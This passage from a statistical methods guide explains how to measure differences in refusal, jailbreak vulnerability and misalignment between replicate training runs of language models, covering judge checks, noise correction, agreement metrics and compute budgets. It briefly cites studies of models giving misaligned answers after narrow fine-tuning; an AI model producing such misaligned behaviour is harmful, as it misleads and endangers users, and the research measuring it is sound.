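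Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. Suppose the answers are a single word, yes or no, and the probability of yes is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. At temperature 1, the expected scores have a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, every score becomes 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4. The same rounding can exaggerate path dependence. If the probability of yes on a prompt is 45% in one run and 55% in its replicate, temperature 0 turns a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. Measuring at temperature 0 is right only if users will run the model at that temperature.

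When the answer is a single token, researchers can read its probability directly and avoid sampling noise. Otherwise they need several answers per prompt. In Miller's example, two answers per prompt reduce the variance of the mean score by a third and four reduce it by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. Replicate runs all answer the same prompts, so a comparison limited to those prompts doesn't include that remaining variance, and its sampling noise keeps falling as the number of answers grows.

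### Checking the judge

To validate a judge, at least two people label a random sample of answers without knowing which run produced them or how the judge labelled them. The researchers measure how well these labels agree, settle the disagreements, and then compare the agreed labels with the judge's. The sample should include answers from every run, or at least from the runs with the most extreme scores.

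Simple agreement is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Larsen's two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. But both labelled most answers as refusals, so judges assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 71.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712), or 0.62. Llama also labelled more answers as refusals than Claude did. It gave that label to 2,520 answers that Claude counted as partial or full compliance, while Claude gave it to only 203 that Llama labelled differently. For the same Llama 3.1 8B answers, the share of prompts whose labels varied was 32% with one judge and 27% with the other. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

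How judge errors affect a replicate study depends on whether the error rates are the same for every run. Let t be the share of real cases that the judge catches and f the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is tp + f(1 − p). With t = 0.95 and f = 0.20, true rates of 20% and 30% are measured as 35% and 42.5%. The 10-point difference shrinks to 7.5 points because these errors multiply every difference by t − f. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the measured difference by t − f, but no single correction works if t or f varies with a run's style. This is a real risk, since Chang and colleagues' judge counted many refusals as compliance.

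A judge can also label the same answer differently each time. For each of 154 of Larsen's prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers at temperature 0. Claude, judging at its default temperature of 1, gave those identical answers mixed labels on nine prompts. A judge at temperature 0 should be more consistent, and reusing one label for all identical answers eliminates this problem.

Researchers need to decide in advance how to label borderline answers. Across Larsen's four models, labels changed on an average of 24.9% of prompts under the three-way scheme. This fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Graded scores raise the same issue. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used a judge that scores misalignment from 0 to 100 and counted scores of 70 or more as misaligned.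 When they repeated the analysis with cut-offs from 50 to 90, the rates changed, but the increase after fine-tuning remained. They reported the mean of three seeds, so this check covers only the average effect. A replicate study would also need to test the spread between runs.

### Incoherent answers and broken models

Bakman and colleagues also had the judge score coherence, and counted an answer as coherent only if it scored above 50. Chang and colleagues used fixed rules that catch repetition and echoes of the prompt. Such filters prevent gibberish from counting as a value judgement, but they can distort comparisons when they remove more answers from one run than from another. Suppose two runs each give 100 answers, 10 of which are coherent and misaligned. All of the first run's answers are coherent, but half of the second run's are not. The misalignment rate is then 10% for both runs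 among all answers, but 10% and 20% among coherent answers. Reporting the share of incoherent answers alongside both rates shows why they differ.

A model can also write fluent sentences and still be too damaged for its answers to be good evidence of its values. A model that can no longer follow instructions may never refuse because it doesn't recognize a request, or may seem safe because it cannot produce anything harmful. Larsen suspects that something similar explains the compliance rate of only 3.0% at temperature 1.

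Researchers should give the model from every run a competence test, made up of questions that have correct answers and written in the same format as the disposition prompts. For refusal, the test could include harmless requests of similar length and difficulty, and questions about which of two requests is more dangerous. If a model fails the test, researchers should report its run separately instead of dropping it.

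### Removing measurement noise

As in the nested design, subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance between runs leaves an estimate of the training variance.

Suppose several replicate runs each answer the same 400 prompts once and show the behaviour on 20% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Sampling error has a standard deviation of at most √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 points. The training variance is then at least about 5² − 2² = 21, which is a standard deviation of about 4.6 points.

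The 2 points are an upper limit because sampling noise only comes from prompts on which the model's answer varies. A model that always shows the behaviour on 80 prompts and never on the other 320 also has a rate of 20%, but it has no sampling noise at all. With K answers to each of N prompts, researchers can estimate the noise variance of a model's mean rate directly:

(1/N²) Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(K − 1)

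Here p̂ᵢ is the observed rate on prompt i. One can also run the whole test K times and compute the variance of the K totals. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that both methods estimate the same quantity, but the second is far less precise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five repeats, the second method's estimate had about 500 times the variance of the first's.

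Wang points out that the prompt-by-prompt method works for sampling seeds but not for training seeds. Sampling affects each answer independently, while a new training run can shift many answers in the same direction. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* uses this fact to estimate how much runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar prompts:

σ² = n/(n − 1) × [variance of the runs' total scores − (1/n²) Σ variance of the scores on prompt i]

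Both variances are across runs, and n is the number of prompts. The term after the minus sign is the variance the totals would have if each prompt's result varied independently between runs. Any excess must come from shifts that affect many prompts together. In the 400-prompt example, the subtracted term can't be larger than 2² either, so a spread of at least about 4.6 points should carry over to new prompts of the same kind.

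This correction removed most of the spread for the standard-size BERT. For 1,000 fine-tunings of the larger BERT, it only reduced the standard deviation of the error rate from 2.24 to 2.08 points, so those runs really differed in quality.

A simpler check is to split the prompts into two halves. If a disposition really differs between runs, the runs that refuse more on one half should also refuse more on the other. The same work split a test in this way for 60,000 image classifiers trained to convergence. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

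### Testing the difference between two runs

When two runs answer the same prompts, the right standard error is the one calculated from the per-prompt differences between their scores. Suppose two runs refuse 20% and 25% of 400 prompts, with one answer per prompt. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points, and the 5-point difference is not significant. If the two runs' scores correlate at 0.6 across prompts, the paired standard error is 1.9 points, and the difference is significant.

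In most of Wang's comparisons of language models, sampling noise exceeded the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question greatly increased the power to detect a difference. All of these tests scored correctness, so the relative sizes of the two kinds of noise may differ for dispositions.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to more than two models with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. For two models, its test statistic is the square of the usual paired t-statistic. A significant result shows that these particular models differ, but measuring path dependence also requires estimating how much the next run is likely to differ.

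### Average rates and disposition profiles

The simplest divergence metric is the standard deviation of the runs' mean rates, after subtracting noise. A developer can use it to judge whether the next run will refuse about as often as this one. The gap between the highest and lowest run is less useful for comparing studies, because it tends to grow with the number of runs.

Equal averages can hide complete disagreement about individual prompts. The table shows the refusal rates of two invented models.

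| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% |

The spread of mean rates is zero, but the correlation between the two disposition profiles is −1. Correlation, however, doesn't detect a uniform difference in rates. If model B refused exactly 20 percentage points more often than model A on every prompt, the correlation would be 1. For this reason, *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with human observers, rejects correlation as a measure of agreement. Correlation is still a good measure of whether two models show a behaviour on the same prompts, as long as researchers also report the mean rates.

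Obvious prompts can inflate the correlation. Suppose two models have unrelated profiles on 100 borderline prompts, where refusal rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Adding 50 prompts that both models always refuse and 50 that both always answer raises the correlation from 0 to 0.86. A high correlation may therefore show only that both models distinguish clearly harmful requests from clearly harmless ones. Researchers can report results on borderline prompts separately, provided they choose those prompts without looking at the runs being compared. With jailbreaks, they can also estimate each template's strength and how hard each request is to refuse, subtract both effects, and correlate what remains.

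### Reliability and Spearman's correction

Sampling noise lowers correlations, because even two identical models would get slightly different profiles. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected r = r/√(ρ_A × ρ_B)

The reliability ρ of a profile is the correlation expected between two independent measurements of the same model. If two profiles have an observed correlation of 0.75 and reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, their correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.75/√(0.90 × 0.85), or about 0.86.

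The odd-even method estimates reliability without any extra sampling:

1. Number the answers to each prompt, and compute one profile from the odd-numbered answers and another from the even-numbered ones.
2. Correlate the two profiles. Call the result h.
3. Since each profile uses only half of the answers, adjust for the full number with the Spearman–Brown formula, ρ = 2h/(1 + h).

If the halves correlate at 0.82, for example, the reliability of the full profile is 0.90. If they correlate at 0.74, it is 0.85.

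With 20 answers per prompt, the reliabilities of Chang and colleagues' first twelve models ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.945 with 20 answers would fall to about 0.46 with one. Scores from two copies of the same model would then correlate at only about 0.46, which a careless reader could mistake for strong path dependence.

The study also contains a good test of the correction. Chang and colleagues trained each of twelve models twice, keeping the same base model and post-training seed and changing only how the software divided the work among GPUs. The two versions had nearly the same weights, so their profiles should have been almost identical. The raw correlation between them averaged 0.945, and the corrected correlation averaged 0.9999.

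Corrected correlations can exceed 1 by chance, and several of these did, by up to 0.004. The correction is much less trustworthy when reliability is low, because it then divides by a small and uncertain number. Reliability is low when a model treats nearly all prompts alike, even with many samples. The correction also doesn't remove consistent judge errors, which appear in both halves.

### Disagreement beyond chance

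Researchers may also want to know how often two runs respond differently to the same request, but raw agreement depends heavily on the refusal rates. Two models that each refuse 90% of prompts, independently of each other, agree 82% of the time by chance, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If two runs with the same refusal rates agree 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

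*Beyond accuracy* applies kappa to whether two systems are right or wrong on the same items. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) criticizes this use for counting two different wrong answers as agreement and for ignoring the models' probabilities. Its alternative, CAPA, uses the probability that the two models would choose the same answer if each sampled one. The first criticism is also a reason to score partial and full compliance separately when measuring dispositions.

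The form of the correction for chance agreement sometimes matters little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studied how often models make the same mistakes, and compared kappa with subtracting chance agreement alone. The two methods ranked pairs of models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Dividing by kappa's denominator changed little because the denominator was between 0.90 and 0.98 on eight of the ten benchmarks. In the refusal example, the denominator is 0.18 and would vary a lot between pairs with different refusal rates, so the choice of correction could matter more.

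Kappa corrects for agreement between unrelated models, but not for differences between repeated answers from the same model. For yes-or-no behaviours, subtraction can remove these differences. If two models show the behaviour on a prompt with probabilities p and q, their answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers from the same model differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first model and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two probabilities from the probability that the models' answers differ leaves (p − q)².

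Averaged over prompts, this excess disagreement combines the differences that mean rates and correlations measure separately:

average of (p − q)² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2s_A s_B(1 − r)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two profiles across prompts, and r is their correlation. For the two models in the table, the first two terms are zero and the last is 2 × 0.125 × 2 = 0.5. When the rates are estimated, researchers have to subtract p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) for each model, or sampling noise will inflate the result.

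### Distances between answer distributions

With more than two labels, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two models' answers to a prompt are. If P and Q are the probabilities of the labels under the two models and M is their average, it is

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose both models refuse a prompt 80% of the time, but one partly complies in the remaining cases and the other complies fully. Their refusal rates are the same, but the divergence is 0.2. The metric doesn't account for how different two labels are, so the divergence would also be 0.2 if the second model gave harmless but irrelevant answers in those cases and the judge had a label for them. Researchers should compute the divergence for each prompt before averaging. If they pool the labels of all prompts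 first, the two models in the four-prompt table look identical.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole texts without a judge. It requires a kernel, which measures how similar two answers are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two answers from model A, plus the same average for model B, minus twice the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the kernel is instead 1 when two answers have the same yes-or-no label and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD on a prompt is 2(p − q)², or twice the excess disagreement.

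Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the MMD to check whether companies that sell access to open models had altered them. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers distributed differently from the original model's.

Small changes are harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* applied the test to smaller models after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. The test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to its 5% false alarm rate. The distance between two instances of the same model could also be large.

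For replicate runs, a significant MMD on whole texts is not very informative, because different weights nearly always produce somewhat different wording, which may have nothing to do with the disposition. It is more useful to compare the size of the MMD between runs with the MMD between two sets of answers from the same model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence needs this baseline too, since random differences between small samples make it positive even when nothing has changed.

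### Runs past a threshold

A developer may care less about the typical spread than about the chance of an unacceptable run. The natural metric is the share of runs that exceed a threshold fixed in advance, such as misaligned answers to more than 10% of prompts. This metric can reveal a rare failure that barely affects the standard deviation. However, it counts a run at 11% the same as one at 90%, and runs close to the threshold can land on either side by chance. If each of 400 answers has a 9% chance of being misaligned, the run will score 10% or more about a quarter of the time.

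Thresholds on individual prompts can also make similar models look different. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliably vulnerable if at least nine in ten of a model's responses to it were not refusals. A prompt that met this standard for one model met it for another model from the same pretraining run only 75.0% of the time. Yet the corrected correlation between two such models averaged 0.984.

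### Clusters of runs

The best first step in looking for clusters is to plot every run's rate. Hartigan's dip test then measures how far the observed distribution is from the nearest distribution with a single peak. Alternatively, researchers can fit one normal distribution and a mixture of two, and check which predicts held-out runs better.

Both approaches need many runs, and noise can hide the groups. An even mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. If the true rates are 40% and 50% and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the two groups merge into one peak. Subtracting the noise variance corrects the overall spread but does not restore the two peaks, so researchers would need more answers from each run.

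Two clear groups of runs also don't prove that training produced two different mechanisms. Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a trait that varies smoothly across runs can still cause them to cluster at both ends. Testing the same runs on prompts of intermediate difficulty helps distinguish these explanations, because a smooth trait should then produce intermediate rates.

### Reversals of a ranking

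Many evaluations rank options, such as training recipes by how safe the resulting models are, or attacks by how well they work. The reversal rate is the share of comparisons in which another run puts two options in the opposite order. It directly measures how often a conclusion from one run would fail to replicate.

Chang and colleagues compared every pair of their 25 pretraining corpora by how often the resulting models failed to refuse jailbreaks. In 23.4% of comparisons, single models ranked the two corpora in the opposite order from the six-model averages. A single model's rate estimated its corpus's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, nearly as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages across corpora. The reversal rate is about what one would expect from errors of this size. If two corpora truly differ by 3.5 points and the errors are normally distributed, single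 models will reverse their order 24% of the time.

Reversals are common when two items are nearly tied, and matter least then, so studies should report the size of the lead along with the reversal rate. Comparing the rankings from two halves of one model's answers shows how many reversals come from sampling noise alone.

### Comparing a disposition with accuracy

To show that accuracy hides differences in disposition, researchers need to measure both on the same runs. They need to subtract the noise from each measurement separately. Otherwise, a small disposition test will seem more variable than a large accuracy test just because of its size. *Signal and Noise* (2025) also averages each run's benchmark score over its last few checkpoints, which smooths out fluctuations late in training, before computing the standard deviation between runs. Researchers who do this for accuracy should do it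 for disposition as well.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* provides a model for this comparison, although it did not measure dispositions. It trained 1,000 image classifiers on photographs and estimated the true spread in their accuracy on several test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches, about 7.6 times as large. Some disposition tests also use prompts unlike the training data, so a similar gap there might reflect the unfamiliar inputs rather than anything specific to dispositions. Measuring accuracy on equally unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

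The scale of the comparison can decide its result. Suppose that, after noise subtraction, misalignment averages 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. There are at least three ways to compare them:

- In percentage points, misalignment varies a quarter as much as accuracy.
- Relative to its mean, misalignment varies 40 times as much. This ratio would change enormously if the mean moved by a fraction of a point.
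- Relative to the largest standard deviation possible at each mean, √(m(1 − m)), misalignment varies about 1.4 times as much.

The ratio to the mean also depends on how researchers label the behaviour. Reporting 99.5% alignment instead of 0.5% misalignment would lower it from 1 to 0.005 for the same models. Percentage points avoid this problem, but they understate differences near 0% and 100%. When all runs refuse 99% to 100% of prompts, a small spread may only mean that the prompts are too easy, and harder prompts could reveal large differences. It is safest to report the mean and the standard deviation in points, and to add the third measure when the two means are far apart.

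Researchers should also plot the disposition against accuracy, with one point per run. If the runs that refuse least are also the least accurate, general damage from training may explain both. If accuracy does not predict refusal among runs that pass the competence test, researchers could not have detected the difference in refusal from accuracy scores alone.

### Which metric answers which question

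| Question | Metric | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Will another run show the behaviour about as often? | Standard deviation of mean rates, after noise subtraction | Report the mean, and check for floor and ceiling effects |
| Will it show the behaviour on the same prompts? | Corrected correlation of disposition profiles | Report borderline prompts separately |
| How often will two runs treat the same request differently? | Kappa or excess disagreement | Measure how often each model disagrees with itself |
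| Do the answers differ in ways that a yes-or-no label misses? | Jensen–Shannon divergence for labels, MMD for texts | Compare with two sets of answers from one model |
| How likely is an unacceptable run? | Share of runs past a threshold | Fix the threshold in advance, and resample runs close to it |
| Do the runs fall into separate groups? | Plot of all runs, dip test or mixture model | Use many runs and many answers per run |
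| Would another run lead to the same ranking? | Reversal rate | Report it by size of lead |
| Does the disposition vary more than accuracy? | Both standard deviations in the same runs, after noise subtraction | Avoid ratios to a mean near zero |

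## How many runs are needed and what they cost

The number of runs a study needs depends on whether the goal is to estimate an average, estimate a spread or detect a rare outcome. Ten replicate runs can give a fairly good estimate of a recipe's average refusal rate, but only a rough estimate of how much the rate varies between runs. They also have a 35% chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one run in ten.

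### Estimating an average

Suppose refusal rates have a standard deviation of 4 points between base runs, 2 points between post-training runs on the same base, and 1 point from measurement. The standard error of the recipe's mean refusal rate is then √(16/B + (4 + 1)/N) points, where B is the number of base runs and N is the number of finished models.

| Design | Finished models | Standard error |
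|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 4.6 points |
| One base run, three post-training runs | 3 | 4.2 points |
| Three base runs, one post-training run each | 3 | 2.6 points |
| Three base runs, three post-training runs each | 9 | 2.4 points |

Repeating only the post-training hardly helps, because the 4 points from the base run remain no matter how many times one fine-tunes the same base model. Chang and colleagues report a similar gain from new base runs. Using three base models with one post-training run each reduced the error in a corpus's average vulnerability to jailbreaks from 3.44 points to 1.99.

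A researcher who does not know the true standard deviation has to estimate it from the same few runs used to estimate the mean, which widens the confidence interval. If s is the standard deviation across independent runs, the 95% interval for the mean is about ±2.5s with three runs, ±1.2s with five and ±0.7s with ten. Going from three runs to five halves the interval, which is a strong reason not to stop at three.

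The bootstrap in *The MultiBERTs* can provide such intervals. It resamples both pretraining seeds and test examples with replacement, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times. The method works poorly with very few seeds. With three, one resample in nine is a single seed drawn three times, and the bootstrap's standard error for the variation between seeds is about 18% too small.

More test prompts do not make up for too few training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, treats the training seed as the unit of replication because 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training runs.

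### Dividing a budget between training and sampling

Let C be the cost of training one more model and c the cost of one more pass through the prompts, with one answer to each. If every model gets n passes, a budget T pays for T/(C + nc) models. With V(train) for the training variance and V(sample) for the sampling variance of one pass, the variance of the mean is

(V(train) + V(sample)/n) × (C + nc)/T

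Only two terms in this product depend on n: ncV(train), which grows with n, and CV(sample)/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of passes is

n = √(C/c × V(sample)/V(train))

In Chang and colleagues' study, post-training took 29.9 H200-hours per model (hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU). Sampling and judging 20 answers to each of 6,226 prompts took 1.87 H200-hours, or about 0.09 for each pass of one answer per prompt. On the 3,212 jailbreak prompts, one pass has a sampling error of at most 0.9 points, while single models typically differed from their corpus's average by 3.44 points. With these figures, the formula gives about five answers per prompt. It would give about 23 if every model had also needed its own pretraining run, at about 745 H200-hours.

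Taking 20 answers instead of five raises the cost of reaching a given precision by only about 4%, and it makes the disposition profiles far more reliable. This reliability matters more in a study of profiles than in a study of average rates.

The same reasoning gives the best number of post-training runs per base model:

m = √(pretraining cost/post-training cost × (V(P) + V(e)/n)/V(B))

With Chang and colleagues' compute figures and the example's standard deviations, m is 2.7. Three base runs with three post-training runs each would take about 2,500 H200-hours and give an error of 2.4 points. Using the same compute for one base run and about 55 post-training runs would give an error of 4.0 points. If someone else has already released the base models, pretraining takes no additional compute, and it is best to post-train each base once before post-training any of them twice.

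### Estimating the spread

Studying path dependence usually requires estimating the standard deviation between runs, which takes more runs than estimating the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, (R − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, where R is the number of runs, s the observed standard deviation and σ the true one. The percentiles of this distribution give the 95% intervals for σ.

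| Independent runs | Lower limit for σ | Upper limit for σ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 s | 6.3 s |
| 5 | 0.60 s | 2.9 s |
| 10 | 0.69 s | 1.8 s |
| 20 | 0.76 s | 1.5 s |
| 50 | 0.84 s | 1.2 s |

With three runs and an observed standard deviation of 4 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2 to 25 points. With two runs, the number used in one study of misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, the upper limit is 32 times the observed value.

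Comparing two spreads is harder still. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. With five runs per condition, one standard deviation has to be about three times another for the difference to be significant, so these differences are too small to rank the sources of randomness. Ten runs per condition would lower the required ratio to about two.

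Pooling helps when many recipes each have a few runs. Chang and colleagues needed to know how much the benchmark scores of small base models vary between seeds, and they had three runs on each of 25 corpora. Each corpus contributes two degrees of freedom, so the pooled estimate has 50, and its interval is only 0.84 to 1.24 times the estimate. Pooling assumes that every corpus produces the same spread, so the average would hide a corpus that makes training unusually erratic.

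### Comparing two recipes

To detect a difference Δ between two recipes at the 5% level with 90% power, each needs about

R = 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

independent runs, where 3.24 is the sum of the normal percentiles for the two error rates (1.96 and 1.28). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies this formula to its three fine-tunings, which scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% and so had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The largest effect in that study, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Its authors could afford neither.

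The figure of 11 is very uncertain. With only three runs, the interval for the standard deviation here is 2.3 to 28 points, so the number of seeds required could be anywhere from 3 to 400. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds before using this kind of formula. Even then, the required number could be half or three times the pilot's estimate.

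Large effects can be detected with few runs. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of methods for cleaning web text, compares two versions of a corpus by pretraining a 400-million-parameter model five times on each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and every run on the better corpus scored higher than every run on the other. By the formula, two runs per corpus would probably have been enough.

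Pairing two post-training recipes, by applying both to the same base models, can save many runs. Suppose the recipes' results differ by 3 points and the standard deviations are those of the earlier example. With separate base models for each recipe, the study needs 49 models per recipe. If it applies both recipes to each base model and compares the two results, the base effect cancels and 12 base models are enough. The effect cancels only to the extent that each base model shifts both recipes' results equally. If one recipe suits some base models better than others, that variation stays in the difference.

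Giving two runs the same seed is a much weaker form of pairing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes one fine-tuning run for each combination of eight models and thirteen harmful datasets. Twelve of the datasets have a harmless control with the same prompts and seed, which the paper says prevents training randomness from causing a difference between the two runs. But the runs train on different answers, and sharing a seed does little to keep runs alike. The control still isolates the effect of the harmful answers on average over many models and datasets, but for a single combination, the difference also includes the chance variation of both runs.

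### Finding a rare outcome

If an outcome occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in R independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^R. Setting this chance to 95% and solving for R gives the number of runs needed.

| How often the outcome occurs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 5 |
| 1 run in 10 | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 |
| 1 run in 500 | about 1,500 |

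The same equation gives an upper limit on p when all R runs are clean, meaning that the outcome never appears. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of this result satisfies (1 − p)^R = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/R. Thirty clean runs therefore rule out a rate above 10%, and the 512 runs of one experiment on the goals of reinforcement learning agents could rule out a rate above 0.6%. This approximation is too high when R is very small. For ten clean runs it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

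Seeing an outcome once does not establish how common it is. One case in 29 runs is compatible with any rate from 0.1% to 18%. The runs also have to be independent at the stage of training that affects the outcome. If a failure depends on the pretraining run, 29 fine-tunings of one base model without that failure cannot show how common it is across pretraining runs.

### When runs fall into two groups

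*Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque, 2026) is a good warning about averages over three seeds. It studies distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The student had 1.5 billion parameters and had to choose the right software function for a healthcare request from two to four candidates. The study compared eight training methods, with three to six seeds for each.

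One method scored 86.5%, 83.8% and 0.9% across three runs. The average is 57.1% and the standard deviation is 48.7 points, but neither is a useful summary because no run scored near the average. In the failed run, the model gave no answer on 107 of the 111 test requests because it wrote out its reasoning and then stopped before naming a function.

A small study can easily miss such a failure. With another method, the first two seeds scored 81.1% and 82.0%, which looks very stable, but the next three scored 48.7%, 31.5% and 62.2%. Sumit and colleagues count the 48.7% and 31.5% runs as collapses and group the 62.2% run with the normal ones, although it is 20 points below the average for ordinary training without a teacher. With five runs, it is hard to tell whether the scores form two clusters or a continuous range with a long lower tail.

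Four methods had no collapse in four seeds, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. If a method collapses in one run out of five, four runs will all look normal 41% of the time. If it collapses in one run out of three, they will do so 20% of the time. (Sumit and colleagues put the chance at 30% to 50%, which is somewhat too high.)

The study measured accuracy, so it shows a failure of capability and is not evidence that runs split the same way on refusal or flattery. But the same arithmetic applies to any score. If half the runs of a recipe refuse nearly everything and the other half refuse almost nothing, three seeds have a one-in-four chance of all falling in the same group. Intervals for the spread that assume normally distributed scores are not valid in such a case, so a study with few runs should report every run's score.

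### What runs cost

The table shows the GPU hours needed for one run and for 29 runs, which give a 95% chance of seeing at least once an outcome that occurs in one run in ten. GPU types differ in speed, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

| Kind of run | Cost of one run | Cost of 29 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter fine-tune, with data generation and evaluation | 0.5 RTX 4090-hours | 14 |
| Post-training of a 1-billion-parameter model (SFT and DPO) | 30 H200-hours | 870 |
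| Pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens | 745 H200-hours | 22,000 |
| Pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens | 15,300 A100-hours | 440,000 |

The first row comes from *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from training data that seem unrelated to the trait. The replication ran about 1,094 pipelines, with five seeds per condition, in about 518 hours on consumer GPUs. At that rate, a search for a one-in-500 outcome would take only about 700 GPU-hours. Many misalignment experiments need about as little compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each fine-tune used one GPU and 4,100 examples, and the main test of broad misalignment sampled four answers to each of 240 prompts.

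The figures in the two middle rows are from Chang and colleagues. Those in the last row are from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They pretrained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture, and each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds. Together, the runs took about 153,000 A100-hours.

Studies tend to use fewer seeds when runs are more expensive. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds per configuration for deliberately misaligned models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one for those with 70 billion because of the cost. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter pretraining runs used about a trillion tokens, so only the most important configuration got three seeds. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model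 Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) is an exception. It used three seeds for nearly every pretraining result up to 3.1 billion parameters, which it notes is uncommon at this scale. One of its 1.3-billion-parameter runs diverged, and a study with a single seed could have had only that run or missed the problem altogether.

### Public suites of replicate runs

Researchers who can't afford to repeat pretraining can start from base models that others have released.

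| Suite | Models | Seeds | What the seed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | BERT, standard size | 25 | Initial weights and data order together |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 5 sizes, 14 to 410 million parameters | 10 per size | Both together, with a few extra runs at 160 million that vary only one |
| DataDecide (2025) | 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion parameters, 25 corpora | 3 per size and corpus | Initial weights and data order together |

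MultiBERTs is now mainly of historical interest, because BERT fills in missing words and cannot act as a chat assistant. Each run took about 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips. Five of the 25 runs each include 28 checkpoints saved during training.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 runs to the existing Pythia models and released 154 checkpoints for each run. Their training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed changes which texts share a sequence as well as the order. At 160 million parameters, they released three runs that vary only the data and three that vary only the initial weights. That is enough to look for a large difference between the two sources, but far too few to compare their spreads.

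*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models in about 820,000 H100-hours. By design, only the models with 1 billion parameters have three complete runs per corpus. At smaller sizes, the plan was to stop the second and third seeds after a quarter of the training, so users have to check how long each checkpoint trained. Three seeds are too few to measure the spread for a single corpus, but the suite's strength is that results can be pooled across 25 corpora. Using the suite saved Chang and colleagues 75 pretraining runs, which would have taken about 56,000 H200-hours, compared with 11,400 for their whole project.

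All three suites contain only base models, so a study of refusal has to add its own post-training. Madaan and colleagues' ten larger models would be more useful for this, but as van der Wal and colleagues note, those models have not been released. The ten models also differ only in their initial weights, so they could not be used to measure the effect of a new data order.

### Ways to save

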